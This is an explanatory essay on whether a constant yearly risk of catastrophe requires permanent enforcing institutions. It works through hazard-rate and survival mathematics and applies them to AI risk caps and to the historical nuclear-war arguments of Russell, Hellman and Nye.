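# Does a recurring risk of catastrophe require permanent institutions? The hazard-rate argument examined

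## What is a hazard rate, and why does a constant one end in ruin?

The hazard-rate argument is about dangers that recur every year. If a technology gives humanity some small chance of destroying itself each year, and that chance never shrinks, destruction becomes almost certain over a long enough time. Some people conclude that only a permanent institution, meaning a body that enforces limits on the technology with no end date, can keep humanity safe. Others answer that a temporary institution is enough if the danger shrinks in the meantime.

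People first made the argument about nuclear weapons. The main case today is advanced AI, where some of the risk figures under discussion are very high. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may run, for example at 1% a month. How strict that cap is depends on how long it stays in force.

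### The terms

The methods come from insurance. Nineteenth-century insurers used them to set profitable rates for covering ships and lives, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards agency. Engineers later applied them to pumps and microchips.

The **hazard rate** is the chance of catastrophe in one period, usually a year, given that none has happened yet. For example, few newborns will die at 97, because few live that long, but anyone who is 97 today faces a high hazard. NIST compares the rate to a speedometer reading, which describes one moment and may be different the next.

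The **survival probability** is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by a given date. The **cumulative hazard** is the sum of the hazard rates over all periods up to that date. The survival probability equals e raised to the power of minus the cumulative hazard. This formula is exact in continuous time and a good approximation when the yearly risks are small.

In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is a little under 12% because the later months only count if no catastrophe has happened earlier. Over ten years the same hazard adds up to 1.2 (a cumulative hazard, unlike a probability, can exceed 1), and the chance of catastrophe is about 70%. Hazards from separate sources also add up, so three companies each at a cap of 1% a month would together produce a cumulative hazard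 of 0.36 in a year and a 30% chance of catastrophe.

### Which catastrophes count

The catastrophes at issue are existential, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a similar definition in their economic model of survival, *Existential Risk and Growth*. The definition descends from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which counted threats to the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life alongside threats of extinction. For AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sorts the possible outcomes into recoverable catastrophe, irreversible collapse of civilization, permanent human disempowerment, and extinction. All but the first count as existential here.

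NIST restricts the term "hazard rate" to the first failure of things that nobody repairs. A car that is repaired and can break down again has a repair rate instead. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) makes the same distinction between harm and ruin. A gambler who has a bad night can earn more money and return, but one who has lost everything can't keep playing. The paper calls this point of no return an absorbing barrier.

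It's easy to confuse the chance of avoiding a catastrophe with the chance that humanity survives. A full-scale nuclear war, for example, might kill most people and still leave survivors who rebuild. If the hazard rate is for such a war, the formulas below give the chance of avoiding it. Treating that as the chance that humanity survives assumes that humanity would not recover from one.

### What happens when the rate stays the same

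Suppose the hazard rate is p every year. The chance of getting through the first year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through the second as well is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through n years is

(1 − p)^n.

Each further year multiplies the survival probability by the same fraction, 1 − p, so it shrinks towards zero. Taleb and colleagues stress that each step looks reasonable. Someone who accepts a tiny risk of ruin as a one-off and survives has just as good a reason to accept it again, yet a person who keeps doing this is eventually ruined with probability 1.

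The formula also gives the mean waiting time, which is 1/p, the sum of the chances of completing 0 years, 1 year, 2 years and so on. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to one half gives the half-life, the time at which the chance of having survived falls to one half, which is about 0.69/p. NIST's *Exponential* gives the same two results for the continuous case. The half-life is shorter than the mean because a few very long survival times pull the mean up.

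| Yearly hazard rate | Mean wait | Half-life | Survival over 100 years | Survival over 1,000 years | Survival over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 69 years | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 693 years | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 6,931 years | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Nearly the same numbers recur along the diagonals because dividing the rate by ten and multiplying the time by ten leaves the survival probability almost unchanged. A lower constant rate therefore delays ruin but does not prevent it.

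Lowering the hazard rate greatly reduces the risk within a lifetime. Over 80 years, a person faces a 55% chance of catastrophe at 1% a year and about 8% at 0.1%. But no constant rate above zero is low enough for every time horizon. A 90% chance of lasting a thousand years requires a yearly hazard of about 1 in 9,500, and a 90% chance of lasting a million years requires about 1 in 9.5 million. Even perfect enforcement that cut the hazard to 0.01% a year and held it there forever would leave humanity on the bottom row of the table, with catastrophe still almost certain eventually. Freezing technology doesn't help either if existing technology carries some risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, stagnation at a positive hazard rate makes survival impossible.

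An early cut in the hazard improves the chance of surviving to a given date more than an equal cut made later. Anders Sandberg shows this in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* with a graph of survival on a logarithmic scale. Survival under a constant hazard is a straight line sloping down, and a cut in the hazard makes the slope gentler from that point on.

The certainty of eventual ruin is a weak conclusion on its own, because it follows from any constant hazard, however small. Asteroids and supervolcanoes already pose a natural hazard, and if it never changes, humanity will eventually go extinct. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) uses the survival formula to estimate how large that hazard could be, given that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than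 one in a million, so the true natural rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the rate is probably lower than that too. A danger this small gives nobody a reason to found an institution this decade. The argument for permanent institutions depends on human-made hazards large enough to matter within centuries, so the size of the rate matters at least as much as the certainty of ruin.

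### Why a probability needs a period

In a Stanford University course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Martin Hellman, an engineer who has long worked on nuclear risk, says that people often ask him for the probability of a nuclear war when they should ask for the probability per year. A risk of 0.1% a year is about 1% over ten years and about 10% over a hundred, so people could quote any of these figures and still agree about the risk.

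People often quote "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, without saying what period it covers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% p(doom) from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is true, but people judge a plane's risk per flight and a reactor's per year. If the 10% covers the next ten years, it corresponds to a constant hazard of about 1% a year. If it covers the time until 2100, the hazard is about 0.14% a year. If it covers all future time, no constant hazard fits, because the total probability approaches 100% under any constant hazard above zero, so anyone who means 10% in this sense is already assuming that the danger will fade.

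Estimates that specify a date are easier to use, but they differ widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) cites a median of 0.38% among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) for AI-caused extinction by 2100, and 25% among a group chosen for being concerned. Spread evenly over 75 years, those come to roughly 0.005% and 0.38% a year. The even spread is an assumption, since either estimate is also consistent with a hazard concentrated in a single decade. Lohn's larger objection is that a single number doesn't show how much of the estimate reflects ignorance. Uncertainty about the rate also changes the long-run arithmetic.

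### What the formula assumes

The formula (1 − p)^n rests on two assumptions, one of which is that the rate never changes. Engineers don't generally expect this of their products. NIST describes the usual pattern as a bathtub curve, in which the failure rate starts high, falls to a constant level for a long stretch, then rises as parts wear out.

The other assumption is that the rate does not depend on what happened before. Statisticians call this property memorylessness, and lecture notes from Auburn University derive it from the constant rate. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years on average, and after surviving those it can expect another 1,000. No near miss or reform in the meantime makes any difference. This describes the clicks of a Geiger counter well, but it fits governments less well, since a bad scare can push them into a treaty and a war can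 leave them more dangerous. Sandberg notes that human responses create long memory effects of both kinds. The fit is only rough even for species. He cites work on fossil foraminifera, a group of single-celled sea creatures, in which the risk of extinction about doubled as a species aged, from 0.08 per million years to 0.17.

Ruin is still certain if the rate varies but never falls below some floor, say 0.01%, because survival can then be no better than in the bottom row of the table. A rising rate is worse. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by AI in which nobody works to reduce the extinction hazard. In one version, the hazard rises slowly, in line with the logarithm of consumption, and eventual extinction is certain. To have any chance of surviving indefinitely, humanity needs a rate that falls towards zero fast enough that the cumulative hazard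 over all future time stays finite.

### The argument in four steps

The case for permanent institutions combines this arithmetic with several claims about technology and politics. Only the step from a constant hazard rate to ruin is mathematical, and each step in the case has a weak point.

1. **The hazard recurs.** The technology stays in the world and puts humanity at risk again every year. *A critic can reply* that much of the danger lies in introducing the technology, and is over once that has gone well.
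2. **A constant hazard ends in ruin.** *A critic can reply* that nobody has shown the hazard to be constant; as one commenter on David Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected, assuming constant risk already guarantees extinction.
3. **Only enforcement can push the hazard low enough.** *A critic can reply*, with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, that technical solutions can lower it as well, and so can growing wealth, which makes societies readier to pay for safety.
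4. **So enforcement must be permanent.** *A critic can reply* that limits need to last only until the danger has shrunk for other reasons.

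## How fast must the risk fall for survival to be possible?

Humanity has a positive probability of surviving forever only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. This is the **finite-total condition**. A hazard rate can fall every year towards zero and still fall too slowly to meet this condition, in which case catastrophe is eventually certain.

In continuous time the condition follows directly from the survival formula, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner note. If the cumulative hazard over all time is 3, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 5%, and if it grows without limit, the chance is zero. Statisticians who study lifetimes know the same result. When the cumulative hazard levels off, some share of the population never experiences the event, and this share is usually called the "cure fraction" (*Is there a cap on longevity?*, 2021).

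### A proof for yearly risks

With yearly risks the exponential formula is only an approximation, so the condition needs its own proof. Write p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on for the hazard rates in successive years, each of them less than 1. The chance of getting through n years is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Suppose first that the hazard rates add up to infinity. For any number p, 1 − p is no larger than e^(−p). The chance of surviving n years is therefore no larger than e^(−S), where S is the sum of the first n rates. As n grows, S grows without bound, so the chance of survival goes to zero.

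If the hazard rates add up to a finite number, there is some year N after which the remaining rates add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe after year N can't exceed that sum, so if humanity reaches year N, it has at least an even chance of never suffering one. The chance of reaching year N is positive because it is the product of finitely many positive yearly chances of survival. Multiplying the two chances gives a positive chance of surviving for ever.

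The proof does not require the hazard to fall smoothly. A few terrible decades lower the odds of survival without reducing them to zero. But a danger that keeps returning at the same strength rules out survival, however rarely it comes. If humanity faced a 1% risk in year 10, another in year 100, another in year 1,000 and so on, with perfect safety in between, the risks would still add up to infinity.

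### Two hazards that fall towards zero

Take yearly risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chances of getting through each year are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and when they are multiplied together each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n.

When the yearly risk has fallen to 1 in 100, the chance of having survived is 1%. At 1 in 1,000 it is 0.1%, and it keeps falling toward zero. The yearly risks add up to infinity because they can be split into infinitely many groups that each sum to more than one half: 1/3 and 1/4, then the next four terms, then the next eight, and so on.

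Catastrophe is certain in this case, yet the survivors' prospects keep improving. Those who survive the year with risk 1/n have an even chance of lasting another n years, and the mean wait for catastrophe is infinite.

Now take risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of getting through the year with risk 1/k² is (k − 1)(k + 1)/k², so most of the factors cancel again:

(1 × 3)/(2 × 2) × (2 × 4)/(3 × 3) × … × (n − 1)(n + 1)/(n × n) = (n + 1)/(2n).

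As n grows, this approaches one half, which is exactly the chance of surviving for ever. The risks add up to about 0.645. For that total, the exponential formula gives 52%, which is slightly too high because the first few risks are large.

Survival is possible if the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t raised to any power above 1, where t is time, but not if it falls in proportion to 1/t itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose larger model has economic growth paying for safety, give an example in which safety measures reduce the hazard in proportion to the square of time, while technology increases it in proportion to time raised to some power k. If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If k is 1.2, the hazard still falls towards zero, but its total is infinite, so the chance of survival is zero. A society can therefore lose any chance of survival by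 accident if it speeds up technology without speeding up safety measures.

### A steady percentage fall

Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the hydrogen bomb, used a much faster decline to argue that nuclear war was not inevitable. In *Is There A Way Out?*, a forum in Harper's (1985), he supposed that the chance of nuclear war was 1% that year and that each later year's chance was 80% of the previous year's. The chance that nuclear war ever happens is then about 5%.

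The yearly risks add up to S = 1% + 0.8% + 0.64% + … . Multiplying every term by 0.8 gives the same series without its first term, so S − 0.8S = 1% and S = 5%. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival gives a 95.1% chance of surviving every year, so the exact total risk is 4.9%.

*Survival Strategies* (2008) measures the total danger of such series in "years at risk", meaning years at the starting level of hazard. If each year's hazard is a fraction b of the last, the whole infinite future is as dangerous as 1/(1 − b) years at risk. Garwin's future contains five, and a future with b = 0.6 contains two and a half.

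The paper's other example is data storage with redundant copies. Suppose someone keeps one copy of a file in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and every copy has a 50% chance of failing in any year. The file is lost only if all the copies fail in the same year, and the chance of that halves each year. The total risk over all future years equals that of 1.79 years at the first year's level, so the file has a 29% chance of lasting for ever. This assumes that the copies fail independently. If there were also a constant yearly chance of a fire that destroys every copy at once, the hazard would never fall below that chance, and the file would eventually be lost.

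The table shows how much depends on the speed of the fall.

| Each year's risk as a share of the last | Years at risk | Chance of catastrophe ever, starting from 1% | Chance of catastrophe ever, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0% | 18.7% |
| 80% | 5 | 4.9% | 40.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 9.5% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 20 | 18.2% | 87.2% |
| 99% | 100 | 63.3% | 99.997% |
| 100% | no limit | 100% | 100% |

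Every row except the last satisfies the finite-total condition, but the chance of survival can still be very small. If the hazard starts at 10% and falls by 1% a year, humanity has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of surviving.

The table also shows that survival doesn't require the risk to reach zero. A risk that starts at 1% and halves every year adds up to 2% over all time. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, reports that advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons argue on the other side that even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. That is true, but it doesn't rule out survival.

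### When the cuts themselves shrink

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues showed in *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989) that cutting the annual probability of war by a constant proportion every year keeps the eventual probability below 1, whatever the starting level. The eventual probability goes to 1 if there are no cuts, or if the proportional cut itself shrinks at a constant rate.

In the last case, surprisingly, the risk falls every year but never approaches zero. Suppose that governments cut the yearly risk of war by 20%, then by 16%, then by 12.8%, with each cut four-fifths the size of the one before. The cuts shrink so quickly that the risk levels off at about 35% of its starting value. If it began at 1% a year, it settles near 0.35%, and from then on the chance of having avoided war halves about every 200 years. The earlier proof that a finite total of hazards leaves humanity some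 chance of survival also shows that a finite total of cuts leaves some of the risk in place.

This seems a realistic worry for any safety programme that does the easy things first. Once a government has installed a hotline or better locks on its warheads, it has to find another measure, which may achieve less.

Humanity can still survive if the yearly percentage cuts in risk shrink. In the example with risks of 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, the first cut is 56%, the next 44% and the next 36%, and a century later the cuts are down to about 2% a year, yet humanity has an even chance of surviving forever. In the example with risks of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which ends in certain ruin, the cuts a century later are about 1% a year. Anyone living then would find it hard to tell from the yearly figures which path they were on.

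Avenhaus and colleagues stress the reduction factor more than the starting probability, and the formula for years at risk supports this emphasis. Halving the starting risk roughly halves the total risk, whereas slowing the yearly fall from 20% to 1% multiplies the total by twenty.

### Existential security

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to all existential risks together. Ord defines **existential security** as a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. If humanity got the risk down to 1% per century and kept it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, which is only about 5% of the time our species has already existed. If instead each century's risk were nine-tenths of the previous century's, starting from 1%, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be a little over 90%. This is the 90% row of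 the table with centuries in place of years.

For survival to be possible, the total risk across all centuries must stay low. The phrase "low and stays low" is slightly misleading, because a constant risk of 1% per century fits it and still ends in catastrophe. The risk can rise in a particular century, provided that the overall trend is downward and steep enough. It never has to reach zero, which Ord thinks would be an impossible and perhaps harmful target.

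Ord describes the total as a budget that humanity can't renew, and the survival formula gives its size. A 90% chance of surviving for ever allows a cumulative hazard of 0.105, shared among all the generations to come. Thorstad (2023) reports in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Ord puts existential risk this century at 16.6%. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.18. On Ord's estimate, this century is on course to exceed the entire budget, and the chance of surviving for ever would stay below 90% even if there were no risk from 2100 onwards.

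Humanity could stay within a risk budget without working harder every century. Ord points out that some work done now, such as identifying the dangers or building institutions to manage them, would also lower the risk in many later centuries. The supply of new dangerous technologies may also run out.

### Targets with an end date

The finite-total condition concerns an infinite future, which humanity probably doesn't have. If the future ends at some date, a constant hazard can be low enough that humanity would likely survive until then. For example, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year adds up to only 1% over a trillion years.

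The highest acceptable constant rate is the budget divided by the number of years in the chosen horizon. A 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years requires a rate of at most about 1 in 95,000 a year, and the same chance of lasting a million years requires at most about 1 in 9.5 million a year.

These targets are demanding by the standards of policy analysis. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year in order to weigh costs over a century or two. As *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out, this rate gives a plausible 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. To meet the 10,000-year target, the rate would have to be about 95 times lower than Stern's.

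The natural risk of extinction is another benchmark. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* estimates that this risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the roughly two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo*. Using only our own species, the limit is 1 in 87,000. The study's most cautious limit excludes only rates that would have given our species less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. By the same standard, the limit for the genus weakens to 1 in 140,000.

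Only survivors can look back at a record of survival, so a long record may prove little. The study models this bias. If early humans had faced a high risk of extinction, the few who lasted long enough to do science would mostly have got there unusually early and would now have a short record behind them. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes large only if scientific observers need a long and nearly fixed time to appear, which the study considers implausible.

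A human-made hazard of 1 in 95,000 a year would meet the 10,000-year target, even though it is at least nine times the probable natural rate. The million-year target requires a total hazard of about one-eleventh of the upper limit on the natural rate. If the true natural rate were close to that limit of 1 in 870,000, humanity would have only a 32% chance of lasting a million years even after eliminating every human-made danger. Treaties on weapons or AI could not then meet the target without some defence against asteroids and supervolcanoes. The natural record offers no reassurance about human-made risks, because our ancestors never faced nuclear or engineered biological weapons.

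### A billion years

Some philosophers consider far longer periods. Thorstad examines a scenario from Nick Bostrom in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, making about 10^16 future lives. Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives. The multiplication is correct, but Thorstad thinks it makes the cut seem smaller than it is.

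Bostrom's reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, so it requires humanity to have at least a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. A billion years is ten million centuries, so if r is the risk per century, the chance of lasting is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For this to reach 1 in 100 million, r can be no more than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, but the formula gives 1.8.) Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20% this century. This apparently tiny reduction therefore requires a risk per century about a hundred thousand times lower than their estimate.

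*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar calculation. A risk of 0.001% per thousand years, or about 1 in 100 million a year, is less than a hundredth of the probable upper limit on natural risk, but it still leaves only a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years.

Thorstad's calculation is right for a constant risk, but it depends heavily on that assumption. If the risk is instead high this century and then drops so far that humanity, if it survives the century, has a 10% chance of lasting the full billion years, then cutting this century's risk by one in ten million is enough to produce Bostrom's reduction, without any effort to lower the risk in later centuries. Thorstad largely sets aside this possibility, the time of perils hypothesis, in the paper, having questioned it in other work. The calculation therefore can't settle whether small reductions today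 have enormous value, but it does show that anyone who believes they do must also believe that the risk will fall a very long way.

### Which horizon should policy use?

Thorstad also objects that people alive today don't control most of the cumulative risk. They can lower the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but they have much less influence over the risk a million centuries from now. A target that depends mainly on those distant centuries is a poor guide to what anyone should do.

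Nye reaches a similar view from the ethics of nuclear deterrence. Nye describes an argument that a 1% chance of nuclear war in forty years becomes 99% after 8,000 years (compounding actually gives 87%). Nye replies that circumstances are more likely to have changed over a longer period, and that people 8,000 years from now may have more pressing concerns than nuclear war. In Nye's view, people today owe future generations a high chance of survival and roughly equal access to the things that matter in life, which doesn't require removing all risk. Nye considers Garwin's 5% a risk people can morally live with.

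The point about change is weaker than it looks, since circumstances can change for the worse. But Nye is surely right that a verdict about the year 10,000 should not decide policy by itself, and there is also a mathematical reason for this. Suppose a hazard starts at 1% a year and falls each year to a half of that, then a third, a quarter and so on. It fails the finite-total condition, so catastrophe is certain eventually, yet the chance of surviving a billion years is about 81%. The hazard that starts at 10% and falls by 1% a year passes the condition, but it almost certainly kills everyone within a few centuries. The first future is the better choice, even though it fails the condition.

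The infinite horizon is still useful for checking whether a plan is complete. A treaty that held the hazard at 0.01% a year would protect the next century well, but later generations would have to find a way to lower it further, and it would be better to know that at the start.

How much the choice of time horizon matters depends on how the hazard changes over time. In Garwin's series, almost nine-tenths of the total risk falls in the first ten years, so someone planning for a decade and someone planning for eternity would judge it similarly. They would disagree sharply about an institution that held the hazard steady at 1 in 95,000 a year, because the chance of survival would be 90% over 10,000 years but 0.003% over a million.

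## What happened when the argument was made about nuclear war?

In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow warned that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years unless governments agreed to restrict them. In *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye reports that Snow concluded nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". That is a stronger claim than Snow's warning, since a bomb can go off by accident without starting a war.

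Mathematics alone can't support either version. A constant hazard has to be about 37% a year to produce a 99% chance of catastrophe within ten years, and Snow would have needed evidence that the danger was that high. The decade passed without a nuclear attack or an accidental nuclear explosion. According to Nye, many people believed Snow would still prove right if the war came within a century. A hazard of 4.5% a year would be enough to make that 99% likely. In the 1980s Helen Caldicott, who campaigned for a freeze on nuclear arsenals, warned again of "a mathematical certainty" if the build-up continued.

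Snow gave scientists better advice in another speech that year, at Dartmouth College. He told them not to exaggerate a danger, even for the best of reasons (Snow 1960, *Honorary Degree Assembly*). On radioactive fallout, for example, they should state an upper and a lower limit and admit that anything in between is a guess. Decades later, an attempt to estimate the risk of nuclear war took roughly this approach.

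### Russell's world authority

The philosopher Bertrand Russell traced the danger more specifically to false alarms. The United States kept bombers ready to leave for the Soviet Union as soon as radar seemed to show an attack. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) describes false alarms caused by flights of wild birds and, at least once, by the moon, in which the bombers had set off before anyone noticed the mistake. A war started by such an error was unlikely in any given month, but Russell thought that over the long cold war governments were predicting, it "becomes almost a certainty".

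This is the hazard-rate argument without a number. On its own, it supports ending the policy of instant retaliation, and Russell called it one of the most urgent reasons for nuclear disarmament. But he didn't expect disarmament to survive the outbreak of a war. In a 1955 statement that Albert Einstein also signed, Russell predicted that both sides would start making H-bombs again as soon as fighting began, because if only one side made them, that side would win. He therefore wanted to abolish war itself, and concluded that a scientific civilization could last only if a single world authority held all the major weapons.

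Under Russell's design, nations would keep only the forces they needed for internal policing, and the authority would have the right to inspect them. Every large unit of the authority's army would mix nationalities, so that no contingent could side with its own country in a crisis. Senior commands would go where possible to people from small countries with no hope of dominating the world. As a first step, Russell proposed a two-year moratorium on provocative acts, during which East and West would set up a committee with neutral countries to suggest settlements. The authority itself had no end date. In a 1945 speech to the House of Lords, he had predicted that a body with sole control of atomic energy would be "a self-perpetuating system", because political habits would grow up around it.

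The authority could manufacture nuclear weapons if it thought them essential, so a great deal would depend on who controlled it. Russell considered the danger that its army might stage a coup and make its commander emperor of the world. He replied that every national state faces the same problem, and that the leading countries have mostly kept their armies under civilian control. He also wanted schools and the armed forces to teach loyalty to the authority, and warned that scientific war might become probable again if this loyalty failed. Such safeguards might make the danger small, but they would leave a residual hazard, meaning risk that persists while an institution is enforcing limits. Russell's own rule was that dangers which people allow to persist "will sooner or later bring retribution", which implies that a constant residual hazard would only delay the catastrophe.

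His best available answer is in another chapter, where he says that after a few generations without war, people would find it as absurd as duelling. If so, the hazard would keep falling under the authority's rule, and humanity might survive indefinitely. But then much of the safety would come from the change in attitudes, and it is less obvious that the authority would have to last for ever.

### Hellman's nuclear roulette

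Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, made the argument in the 1980s. His *Nuclear War* starts with a game of Russian roulette. Someone who plays once a day with one bullet in a 600-chamber revolver can expect to live a hundred times as long as someone with the usual six chambers. The chance of dying in the first month is only about 5%, but anyone who keeps playing will eventually be shot.

Hellman compares the risk of nuclear war to a game of Russian roulette played with civilization. He counts many kinds of events as pulls of the trigger, including every small war that touches the interests of the great powers, every test missile that strays off course, and every custodian of nuclear weapons who drinks on the job. The United States had 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980 alone. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was an especially dangerous pull, with President Kennedy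 putting the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even".

Hellman concluded that over a century all these small risks make nuclear war "virtually inevitable". If that means a 95% chance, it requires a hazard of about 3% a year. The 1% a year he later favoured gives a 63% chance over a century, which is a terrible risk but well short of inevitable.

Hellman thought a freeze would help, but that neither a freeze nor halving the world's 50,000 weapons would change the outcome. Even if countries abolished them all, people would still know how to build new ones and would be under tremendous pressure to do so in a war. Russell had made almost the same point in his 1955 statement. But Russell wanted an authority strong enough to stop anyone from rearming, while Hellman wanted countries to stop threatening force and fighting small wars. Hellman called for "a totally new way of thinking",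 which no institution would enforce.

The point about knowledge is correct, but it doesn't show that abolition would achieve little. With no assembled weapons, nobody could launch a nuclear strike on a false alarm. A government that decided to rebuild its arsenal would need time, and others might notice and respond. Abolition could therefore greatly reduce the hazard without eliminating it. Survival doesn't require zero hazard, but the remaining hazard must keep falling, and Hellman gives no reason why a new way of thinking could not wear off after people adopted it.

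### Coins and loaded dice

Nye objects mainly to the comparison with games of chance. Someone who flips a coin ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one head, assuming no flip affects the next. Nye thinks human affairs are more like loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. He argues that the risk of nuclear war was lower in 1963 precisely because it had been higher in 1962. A purely accidental war might fit the coin model, but Nye considers such wars rare, and a limited one might lead governments to try to prevent a larger one.

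This is a good objection to treating every year alike, but the chance of surviving many years is still the product of the chances of surviving each one, provided that each year's chance takes into account everything that happened before it. Dependence between years changes those yearly chances, and the chance of surviving many years depends heavily on whether the change lasts.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a crisis like the one over Cuba, and that one such crisis in four ends in nuclear war. The mean wait for war is then 200 years. Now suppose that every crisis that ends peacefully frightens governments so much that another is impossible for ten years, after which they return to their old habits. Each year's risk now depends on the past, as Nye says, but the mean wait rises only to 230 years, and war is still certain to happen eventually.

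Humanity has a chance of avoiding nuclear war forever only if the lessons from each crisis accumulate. If each crisis that ended peacefully halved the chance that the next would end in war, from 25% to 12.5% and so on, the chance of never having a nuclear war would be about 58%.

One crisis can also make the next more likely. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes how the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and the covert operations that followed, helped to bring Soviet nuclear weapons to the island. The humiliation also increased American public support for a second invasion. In September 1962 Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, each issued a public warning that left them less room to compromise in October. The danger continued after Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, and American invasion plans peaked more than two weeks later, on 15 November.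 Nye's example of 1962 and 1963 is plausible, but 1961 and 1962 are an equally good example of the opposite effect.

Nye also challenges the long-run figures that advocates of abolition use. One of their examples, a risk that halves every year, doesn't make war inevitable. A 1% risk every 40 years gives an 87% chance of war within 8,000 years, not the 99% they claim.

The choice of example matters more than the slip. A risk of 1% in 40 years is only 0.025% a year, and Nye can fairly reply that a great deal will change in 8,000 years. At 1% a year, though, the chance of war passes 50% after 69 years and reaches 99% after 458. The hope that circumstances will change is much less reassuring over those periods, especially the first.

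Like Russell and Hellman, Nye starts from the fact that nobody can abolish nuclear knowledge, but he reaches a different conclusion from either. He opposes unilateral disarmament because it might embolden aggressors and so increase the chance of war. In The Strategist, he accepts nuclear deterrence under certain conditions, including that governments reduce the near-term risk of war and rely less on nuclear weapons over time. He doesn't say what would make successive governments keep meeting these conditions for as long as the weapons exist.

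### How large is the yearly risk?

For most of this debate, nobody had a serious estimate of the hazard rate. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) searched seven decades of literature and found only a handful of studies that modelled or measured it, including the 1989 model in which the risk declines each year. In a letter to Inference (2018), Hellman wrote that he knew of no government that had estimated the risk of deterrence failing and destroying civilization. A former senior official in nuclear command and control once told him that the public should not learn how risky deterrence was, because they might demand complete disarmament, which the official thought even more dangerous.

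It's hard to measure the rate of something that has not happened, but near misses provide some evidence. Hellman's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. Its tyres, however, had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on ordinary airliners, and more than one failure in ten had pierced a fuel tank. The fatal crash began the same way. An analyst who had looked at the partial failures could have seen before the crash that the plane was dangerous.

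In 2008 Hellman applied this method to nuclear war and estimated the risk at 0.02% to 0.5% a year. He considered only one route to a full-scale war, a superpower crisis that escalates. He estimated how often events occur that could set off such a crisis, the chance that one of them does, and the chance that the crisis then leads to nuclear war. He put the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at anywhere from 1% to 50%, which is one reason the final range is so wide. Hellman regards the result as a lower bound because he left out every other route. Even so, he calculated that the risk to people is as great as that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants.

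Hellman later estimated the risk at about 1% a year, give or take a factor of about three. *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021) gives the reasoning. A rate above 10% a year is implausible because the world has gone about 60 years without a nuclear attack. A rate below 0.1% a year would mean that deterrence could be expected to last for about a thousand years. At the historical pace, that period would include around ten crises as serious as the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Hellman doubts that the world would get through so many.

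The upper limit is sound, but the lower one depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and Kennedy's circle disagreed about that. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100. With one such crisis every 66 years, Bundy's figure implies a hazard from such crises of about 0.015% a year, well below Hellman's lower limit. Kennedy's odds imply 0.5% to 0.8%. Even using Kennedy's odds, Hellman would have to include other routes to war, or assume more frequent crises, to reach 1%.

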